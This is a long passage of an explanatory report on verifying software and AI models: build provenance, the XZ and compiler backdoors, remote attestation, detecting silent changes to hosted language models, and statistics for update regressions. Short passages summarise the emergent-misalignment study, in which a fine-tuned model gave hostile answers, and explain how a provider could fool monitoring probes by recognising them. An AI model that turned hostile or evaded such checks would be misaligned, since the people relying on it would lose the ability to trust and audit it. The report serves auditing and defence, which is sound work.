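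Even with perfect isolation, a producer could ship harmful code, knowingly or not. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports such a case from September. An attacker used an npm package maintainer's account for 105 minutes, changed the release script so that it would publish unattended, and added malicious code to the source. The normal pipeline built the malicious version, which was the latest release for nearly 36 minutes and had valid provenance identifying the attacker's revision of the source. The provenance record is still in the public transparency log. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, found no technical flaw in GitHub or npm and described every action in its report as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key."

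No build level would have prevented that attack, because the build platform worked as intended. SLSA's newer Source Track might have. It records how a change entered the repository, including whether anybody reviewed it, and a customer can refuse software whose source changes had no second reviewer. An attacker with one stolen account would then need an accomplice or a careless reviewer to approve the change. Few npm users were probably requiring such evidence in August 2026. That month, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

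### XZ Utils and the slow logins

Review is weaker still when the attacker is one of the maintainers. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, they released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through the remote login service. The releases had a maintainer's genuine signature, and several Linux distributions included them in their development versions.

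Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in performance when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the compression library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first backdoored release and before the backdoor had reached the main stable distributions.

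Provenance could have helped a little. The attacker had put most of the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the script that activated it was only in the downloadable release archive. A record of how the archive was made, or a comparison with the repository, would have revealed the extra script. But maintainers often add generated files to such archives, so a difference alone was not alarming. The attacker, a co-maintainer, could also have put the script in the repository, at a higher risk of discovery. Anyone who rebuilt the software from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

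The release's behaviour revealed the backdoor when its paperwork had not, but the way this happened offers little reassurance. Routine tests of the login service would have passed, because the backdoor acted only on requests signed with the attacker's key. Freund found it while looking for something else, and might have missed it if it had run faster.

### Thompson's compiler

Suppose somebody had read every line of XZ's source and every build script. They would still have had to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The trick takes four steps:

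1. The attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once, installs the result and puts the original, clean source back.
4. Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another altered compiler.

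From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean, but the login program still accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of inspecting source code can certify a program if its compiler is untrusted. Build provenance wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the record would correctly list the clean source and the usual compiler. Independent rebuilders wouldn't detect it either if they all used that compiler.

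David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling, which he set out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, is a good partial answer. It needs a second compiler $T$ from a different origin. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler and $s$ its published source. The investigator compiles $s$ with $T$, and then compiles $s$ again with the result:

$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s), \qquad Y \stackrel{?}{=} A$$

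$X$ will not have the same bytes as $A$, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave the same way. So if $A$ came from $s$, and compiling is exactly repeatable, $Y$ and $A$ should be identical. A hidden change in $A$ would make them differ, unless $T$ contained the same change. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read and understand the source.

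### Why a training record does not describe a model

Developers can keep provenance for AI models too. A complete record would list every document in the training data, the training code, the settings, the order of the data and the random seed, which is the number that fixes all the chance choices in training. In principle, these determine the weights:

$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D, c, r)$$

where $D$ is the data, $c$ the code and settings, and $r$ the seed. Exact repetition is hard in practice, since large training runs spread arithmetic over many processors and small rounding differences accumulate. But suppose it worked. An outsider could rerun the training and confirm that nobody had swapped the weights or slipped in unlisted data.

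Knowing which data and code produced a model would still not tell an outsider what the model does. Engineers can read a thermostat's source code to see when it will turn on the heating, but a language model's training code only specifies how to adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts its data well. Those numbers determine what the model will do with a new request, and nobody can yet reliably work that out by inspecting them, let alone by inspecting the data and code that produced them.

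Models with nearly identical training records can behave very differently. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of one language model on the same data, varying only the random choices made in training. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentences that tested whether they recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A training record would include the seed that determined each copy's random choices, but no one can tell from a seed which copy will fail.

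Reading the training data doesn't establish whether a model will behave safely either. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of programming answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming. This wider effect did not appear when the examples included a request for insecure code for a security class. The two training records would have looked much alike to a reviewer, and the researchers found the difference in behavior by asking the models questions.

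## Whether the running system is the one that was tested

Test results apply only to systems that run what the engineers tested, so customers need a way to check that theirs do. A router's owner can check by requesting a signed report from it. People who use an AI model over the internet usually get no such report and have to judge from the model's answers.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

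When a device starts up, a small built-in program runs the bootloader, the bootloader runs the core of the operating system, and the operating system runs the applications. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash where later programs can't rewrite it. In remote attestation, the device sends a signed copy of those hashes to another party to check.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) names three roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself, the verifier checks the report, and the relying party acts on the result. For example, a hospital server might refuse to send patient records to a machine that fails the check.

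Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, explain how this works for routers, switches and firewalls. The device needs a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and registers. The process has five steps:

1. The built-in program hashes the bootloader and passes the hash, $m$, to the TPM. The manufacturer has to protect this first program by other means, such as memory that nobody can rewrite.
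2. The TPM combines $m$ with the value already in one of its registers: $R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$. Software can add to a register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice.
3. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, and so on. The device also writes each hash to an ordinary log, with details of the program it belongs to.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip.
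5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the logged hashes with a list of expected ones, called reference values. These usually come from the manufacturer, which signs them.

Suppose an intruder replaces the bootloader. The new bootloader can record false hashes for every program that starts after it, but the built-in program has already recorded the new bootloader's hash. If the intruder deletes that entry from the log, the value computed from the log no longer matches the one that the TPM signed. Sending a report from before the break-in won't work either, because it contains the wrong random number.

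The check is simplest for the first few programs, which always start in the same order and so produce a single expected value. An operating system starts programs in a varying order, which changes the result even when the hashes are the same. The verifier then has to check the log, which may list thousands of files. Manufacturers usually record code and configuration in separate registers, so an owner can also check whether a security setting has changed.

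### What a matching report leaves open

A matching report shows which software the device loaded, but not whether it behaves well. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the owner to decide whether the software is the correct package for the job. Birkholz and colleagues describe a passing device as being in a good state "(for some value of 'good')".

The verifier compares the device's hashes with the manufacturer's list, so if the manufacturer releases a faulty version and lists its hashes, every device running that version passes. A Linux machine with the backdoored XZ library would have matched the reference values of any distribution that had adopted it. After the backdoor was discovered, an owner with thousands of machines could still have searched their attestation reports for the bad version.

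Attestation can also miss a fault between the parts of a system even when every part passes. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which each part reports on itself and a lead part collects the reports. In the 2025 Jeep recall, the fault was in the communication between two modules, so attestation could still have confirmed that both were running exactly the software Jeep had released.

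The report also describes the device as it was at startup, so an intruder who takes over a program while it is running may leave no trace in the registers. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running programs from their method, describing it as a problem researchers are still working on. They also warn that a thief who moves a TPM into a counterfeit device may be able to make the counterfeit pass verification.

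Birkholz and colleagues include AI models among the uses of attestation, but in their example it protects the model's owner. A device must prove that its software is trustworthy before the owner sends it the model or the decryption key. A customer would instead need proof from the provider's servers of which weights, serving code and system prompt they had loaded. Even that would not guarantee the same answers, because identical files can behave differently on different servers.

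### Why identical weights can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, $z_i$, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The setting $T$, called the temperature, controls how much the choice varies. At a temperature close to zero, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score.

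The scores depend slightly on the order in which a chip does its sums, because computers round numbers. Anthropic calculates Claude's token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight binary digits of precision. In that format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Chips add up thousands of such numbers in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the compiler and how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size).

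In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1, a commercial model, over two weeks and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities it gave for the next token. These values fluctuated around their averages, although the request never changed. One cause is that a request's probabilities depend on the other requests in its batch, so other users' requests can affect the answer a user gets.

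Most of these fluctuations don't change the answer. But when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then depends on that choice.

Other parts of the serving stack can have much larger effects. A fault in the sampling code can remove the best token from consideration, and a routing error can send a request to a server with the wrong settings. A new system prompt can change the model's opinions, as happened with Grok. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users received Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

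### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is unusually detailed about how the serving stack can degrade a model whose weights have not changed. The three bugs overlapped in time:

| Bug | Dates in 2025 | What went wrong | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Some short requests went to servers configured for very long ones | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
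| Server misconfiguration | 25 August to 2 September | Servers gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not published |
| Compiler fault | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; share not published |

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong place. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% two days later.

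About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A low error rate can affect that many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 50 has a $1 - 0.992^{50}$, or 33%, chance of being affected. The actual errors were less evenly spread because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tend to go to the same server. Some people therefore got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

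The error rate also depended on where customers bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Google's Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004%.

Anthropic misconfigured servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

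The compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They had written the calculation for 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted parts of it to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes didn't, and that token was dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

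In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which its engineers thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

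Remote attestation would probably not have revealed the compiler fault, since the servers were running the code that Anthropic had meant to install.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before these changes went out, Anthropic's normal process included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a release to a small canary group. The company admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss it.

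A small calculation shows how difficult the routing error would have been to spot. Suppose a share $q$ of requests goes to the wrong server, and the answers from that server are right less often by an amount $d$. Average accuracy then falls by $q \times d$. With $q$ at 0.8% and $d$ at 10 percentage points (an invented figure), the fall is 0.08 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, chance alone gives a standard error of

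$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points},$$

about 16 times the effect. Even at the peak of 16%, the fall would have been only 1.6 points. And a benchmark could detect the error only if its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests.

Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to traffic.

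Customers learned little from Anthropic's first announcements. In a status notice quoted by Willison in *9th September 2025* (2025), the company said that the bugs had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests over almost a month. Eight days later, it reported in its postmortem that the figure had reached about one request in six. The notice also listed the compiler problem as resolved, but Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

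Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the serving stack from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Continuous evaluation should help catch routing errors, but the Claude Code bug of March 2026 would still have been easy to miss, because a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it to trigger the bug.

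### Testing a hosted model from outside

A customer who can't inspect a provider's servers can still compare the service's current answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, or with the service's own answers from last month. The customer can use a statistical method called a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. The customer sends the same prompts to the reference model, P, and to the service under test, Q, and collects several answers to each. To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then averages these counts over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

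$$D = \overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\overline{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, $\overline{k}_{QQ}$ is the same for the service, and $\overline{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between an answer from the reference and one from the service. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ close to zero. To find out how large $D$ can get by chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate $D$ each time. If the original $D$ is larger than nearly all the recalculated values, the two sources probably differ.

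In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting models that had been compressed or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could usually tell when a model had received extra training, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

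Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test run on them, and the answers from one differed from the original Llama model's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

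A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI's services passed every test, although the company had disclosed using compressed weights, which could affect the answers. Only one other company disclosed any change that could do so. Perhaps the models in the audit weren't compressed, or the effect was too small for the test to detect. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and says that he did the work at Stanford and that the team did not share it with any of the providers before publication.

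The test would also have struggled with Anthropic's routing error. If a share $q$ of requests goes to a differently behaving server, and $D_{\text{full}}$ is the distance when all of them do, then

$$D = q^2 \, D_{\text{full}}.$$

At the peak of 16%, $D$ would have been less than 3% of its full value, and at 0.8% it would have been practically zero. Sticky routing is another problem, because it may send all of a customer's test requests to a healthy server, or all to a faulty one.

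### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

Comparing whole answers is expensive for anyone who wants to check a service every hour. Several later methods get more information from each request.

The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the customer generates about 100 answers on a trusted local copy and finds where the service's answer ranks among them by the local model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The customer needs the model's weights to run the local copy, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

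Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities instead of answers. They send the letter "x", request a single token in reply and record the log-probabilities returned with it. They repeat this ten times for each version, average each token's log-probabilities and measure how far apart the two sets of averages are. As before, shuffling shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

They compared this with two older methods on 290 altered copies of five small models. Some had extra training, and others had missing weights or added noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance).

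| Method | Requests in each check | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the lower cost is a clearer advantage than the higher accuracy. But log-probability tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing did so only when half were removed. All three had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of extra training that adds a small set of new weights to a model. The largest model in the comparison had 8 billion weights, so the accuracy figures may not apply to the biggest commercial models.

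The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to watch 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of those providers, they found 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one per service per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. Nobody outside the companies could confirm these changes, and some may have been harmless, such as a move to different chips.

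Hourly testing also requires a strict threshold, because a test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

The main limitation of log-probability tracking is that many providers don't reveal log-probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to AI models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a method that doesn't need them. It uses "border inputs", prompts that give the model's two most likely first tokens almost equal probability.

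At a low temperature, a border input makes a tiny change easy to see. For two tokens whose scores differ by $\delta$, the probability of the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

Suppose the scores are tied, and an update then moves them apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher-scoring option rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a customer would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, and a handful of requests is enough.

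A customer can find border inputs without knowing anything about the model, by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services in the study, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers. They report that it detects changes about as well as log-probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of other methods that use only the answers.

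Customers who buy through a relay, a service that passes requests on to another company's model, have a further reason to check which model they are getting. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for this.

A dishonest provider could defeat any of these tests. For example, it could recognise a lone "x" that arrives every hour and answer it with the original model. Short prompts also exercise very little of the system, so a test that stops after one token can't reveal a fault in a web search tool or in the later turns of a long conversation.

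### Different does not mean worse

A customer who detects a change in a model's behavior doesn't know what caused it. *Test Before You Deploy* lists four possible causes that look the same to the customer: new weights, revised safety rules, a change to the serving system and ordinary randomness. The customer can rule out randomness by taking enough samples, but needs the provider's help to tell the other three apart.

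The size of a change also doesn't show how much damage it does. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of Llama services with the difference in their scores on programming problems. Distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the score differences. Some pairs were far apart but scored equally badly, because one service wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

Perplexity's failed audits show how hard the results can be to interpret. In three sample continuations of an encyclopaedia entry about a book, its service named the same publisher and year each time, while the continuations from Meta's weights varied more. A customer who wanted consistent answers might prefer Perplexity's version, while a novelist might miss the variety.

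A sensitive test can also fail because of a correct repair. When Anthropic replaced the faulty approximate method with an exact one, it warned that the new method might choose slightly differently among the less likely tokens. A customer who compared Claude's answers in October with ones recorded in July, before any of the bugs, could have found a difference and concluded that the problem was still there.

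The best-known study of changes in a hosted model led to a similar dispute. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy*. Many people took this as evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the newer version had mostly changed its formatting. It had begun to put marks around its code so that chat programs would display the code properly. The marks are not valid code, so an answer that included them failed the test even if the program inside was correct.

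The objection is right that the test didn't measure GPT-4's programming ability fairly. But a company whose software ran the answers without removing the marks would still have had a sudden and serious failure, although someone copying code from a chat window would not have been affected.

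## Comparing the new version's behaviour with the old

The dispute over GPT-4's formatting arose because a test can show that two versions differ without showing which one is right. To call a change a regression, a tester needs a way to judge the result, which software engineers call an oracle. Methods for testing an update differ mainly in which oracle they use, and each misses the faults that its oracle can't detect.

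### Kinds of test

| Kind of test | How the tester judges the result | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification test | Against a written requirement | A breach of that requirement | Anything nobody specified |
| Old-against-new comparison | Against the old version's output | Unintended side effects | Faults that both versions share |
| Metamorphic test | Against the same version's answer to a related input | Answers that depend on irrelevant details | Answers that are consistently wrong |
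| Fuzzing | By watching for crashes and hangs | Mishandled or malicious input | Wrong behaviour without a crash |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | By measuring a real device in simulated surroundings | Faults of timing, power and communication | Conditions missing from the simulation |
| Policy check | By comparing the update's contents with a list of rules | Forbidden or missing operations | Behaviour that no rule covers |

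Suppose engineers are testing version 1.1.0 of ENISA's thermostat firmware, which fixes the input flaw in 1.0.0. In a specification test, they send it the kind of data that 1.0.0 wrongly accepted and check that 1.1.0 rejects it. A comparison of the two versions would flag that rejection as a difference, and somebody would have to mark it as intended. But the comparison could also reveal a problem that nobody had thought to forbid, such as the new firmware switching on its radio twice as often and draining the battery.

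Metamorphic tests are useful when nobody can write down the right answer in advance, because the tester only has to know how two answers should be related. If someone adds a stray space to a question about a medicine, a chatbot's advice should stay the same. Other changes should alter the answer in a known direction. Inserting "not" into a film review should reverse whether a program classifies it as favourable, and raising a thermostat's target temperature should never turn the heating off.

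A fuzzer is a program that feeds software thousands or millions of random or damaged inputs. Engineers often fuzz firmware in an emulator, because a small chip can fail without leaving any sign of what went wrong. They can also send the same random inputs to the old and new versions and investigate every difference, which lets fuzzing find faults that don't cause a crash.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control board to a computer that simulates everything around it, such as the sensors, the boiler and the house. They can then test how the board handles a freezing night, a weak battery or a power cut halfway through the installation. A test bench could have shown the fault behind the 2025 Jeep recall only if it had included both modules involved. Because a real device runs at its normal speed, Nest's fault would have taken about two weeks to appear on the bench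 unless the engineers had found a way to speed up the thermostat's clock.

### Checking an update against a policy

A policy check examines what the update contains instead of running it. Dejon, Caputo and colleagues, in *Automated Security Analysis of IoT Software Updates*, presented a tool of this kind, IoTAV, in 2019. It works on firmware for small connected devices and doesn't need the source code, so a manufacturer can use it on components from other companies:

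1. The tool extracts the application from the firmware file.
2. It reconstructs the program's possible execution paths, and keeps only the operations that matter for security, such as writing files, encrypting data and using the network.
3. A model checker, a program that searches every path in such a map, looks for one that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds none, the server packages the update for release. Otherwise it discards the update and sends the maintainer the details.

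One of the rules was roughly

$$\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{G}\,(\text{send} \Rightarrow \text{encrypt}),$$

which means that on all paths (A) and at every point along them (G), a program that sends a message must have encrypted data. A second rule required encryption for stored files, and a third banned a list of old functions in the C programming language that often lead to security flaws.

The researchers tried these rules on 31 applications for RIOT, an operating system for small devices. IoTAV could analyse 28 of them and reported 26 violations. Of these, 22 were uses of the banned C functions, which appeared even in RIOT's "hello world" sample, so most of the violations are weak evidence of danger. In a more serious violation, a program published its sensor readings unencrypted, which the researchers confirmed by reading the source code and intercepting the traffic.

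IoTAV missed another program that also sent its data unencrypted, because the program used a sending function that was not on the policy's list. Dejon and colleagues also note that their model records that an operation has happened but not that its effect has ended, so it still treats a file as closed after a program reopens it. The analysis took between 35 seconds and just over two hours per application on a basic PC, which is fast enough for most releases. However, it requires a version of the firmware that still contains its function names, which manufacturers often remove.

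The formal proofs that Tacchella and colleagues attach to updates compare the new version with the old more directly, but a program can keep the same execution paths and still behave differently. In the researchers' example, a program prints a personal greeting if the user types at least one name. Changing the condition to exactly one name leaves the map of paths the same. A thermostat update that heated the house when it was too warm instead of too cold could also pass.

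These proofs also grow quickly with the size of the function. A proof about a function with eight blocks of code took up 418 kilobytes, and one for 64 blocks took up 104 megabytes. The test device, a Raspberry Pi 4, ran out of memory trying to check the larger one. For the sample updates it could handle, checking took from six seconds to almost six minutes.

### Negative flips

Evaluators have to count a language model's right and wrong answers because policy checks and proofs don't work on them. A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression* gives an example in which the old model, Qwen2.5, chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, matching the answer key, while its successor chose the howler monkey. A positive flip is a wrong answer that the update corrects.

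Suppose a developer gives 1,000 prompts to both versions of a model:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%, and an announcement would probably mention only that. But the update also breaks 25 of the 900 answers that used to be right:

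$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{25}{900} \approx 2.8\%.$$

A customer who had checked those 900 answers and come to rely on them would find that about one in 36 was now wrong.

Researchers calculate this rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early study of the problem in image recognition, divides by all the items, which would give 2.5% here. The choice matters more when the old version was weak. If it had got only 300 answers right and the update had broken 25 of them, the two rates would be 8.3% and 2.5%. A third measure, from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), is the share of the new version's errors that the old version didn't make. In the original example, it is 25 out of 85, or 29%.

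All of these measures require somebody to know the right answers. The behavioural drift measured in *RADE*, the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, does not:

$$D = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\,],$$

where $g(x)$ is the type of outcome for request $x$. If the old version answered all 1,000 prompts and the new one passed 30 of them to a person, $D$ would be 3%. If both versions answered every prompt, $D$ would be zero, despite the 65 answers that flipped one way or the other. The measure is therefore best at catching an assistant that has quietly started to refuse more requests, or to approve more refunds.

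An update can also make a model easier to fool, even if its answers on unaltered inputs stay correct. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts robustness flips, which are cases where small hostile changes to an input didn't fool the old version but do fool the new one. After an update, a spam filter might still catch every spam message in the developer's test set, but miss the same messages once a spammer alters a few characters.

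### How often updates break answers

Negative flips are common even when an update looks like an improvement. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), which brought the measure to language models, found them after the slightest changes to the training process. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates above 60% for some tasks and updates, though the highest figures may partly reflect how the outputs were scored. When the score is a continuous measure of how closely a summary matches a reference, almost any rewording counts as a small loss or gain.

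Updates with small gains tend to have more negative flips. In one comparison in *MUSCLE*, updating Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, with a negative flip rate of 10.3%. Updating Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by more than eight points, with a negative flip rate of 3.1%. The change in accuracy is the difference between positive and negative flips, so accuracy can stay almost the same even when there are many of both.

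The programming tests in *No Universal Signal* give similar results for more recent models. The tests used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, of which the old models had solved between 43 and 125. Each updated model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. Yet every update had raised average accuracy across the study's tasks, by between 4 and 29 points.

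### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show that an update is safe

Before reading much into 25 negative and 40 positive flips, a developer should check whether chance could explain the imbalance. McNemar's test does this using only the items on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the test statistic is

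$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(25-40)^2}{25+40} \approx 3.46,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. In other words, two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. (An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 8%.) Most researchers require less than 5%, so they would report no significant difference in accuracy.

That phrase means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two versions, though people often take it to mean that they are equally good. The results are compatible with the new version being anywhere from 0.1 points worse to 3.1 points better.

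The mistake is more dangerous with a small test. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts concern doses of medicine, and the new version gets 92 of these right where the old one got 95, with five negative flips and two positive ones. The exact p-value is 0.45, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference, yet the new version could be as much as eight points worse on those questions. A significant difference would be even harder to find with only 20 prompts, so a developer who relies on this standard is more likely to pass if it tests less.

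A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer decides in advance on a margin $\delta$, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and then starts from the assumption that the new version is at least that much worse:

$$H_0:\; a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} \le -\delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1:\; a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} > -\delta,$$

where $a$ is accuracy. The update passes only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, the developer calculates the lowest plausible value of the difference,

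$$L = \frac{c-b}{N} - 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N},$$

and checks that it is above $-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of prompts.

For all 1,000 prompts, $L$ is about −0.1 points, so the update passes with a margin of one point. For the 100 prompts about medicine, $L$ is roughly −8 points, and the update fails even with a margin of five. The developer hasn't established whether the update gives worse advice on doses. A larger test would settle this, though detecting a change in rare failures takes far more prompts.

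Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm, which statistics can't supply. A loss of one point might be acceptable for the tone of emails but not for drug doses. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose one that the update meets. An update should have to pass a separate test for each serious kind of harm, because the 25 answers it broke may matter more than the 40 it corrected. Requiring it to pass every test doesn't make it easier for a bad update to get through, but does make a good one more likely to fail a test by chance.

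Small permitted losses can also add up. Ten updates in a row could each pass despite being just under one point worse than the last, leaving users with a model almost ten points worse. Medical researchers call this problem biocreep when it occurs in drug trials. Developers can prevent it by also comparing each update with a fixed earlier version.

### Alteron

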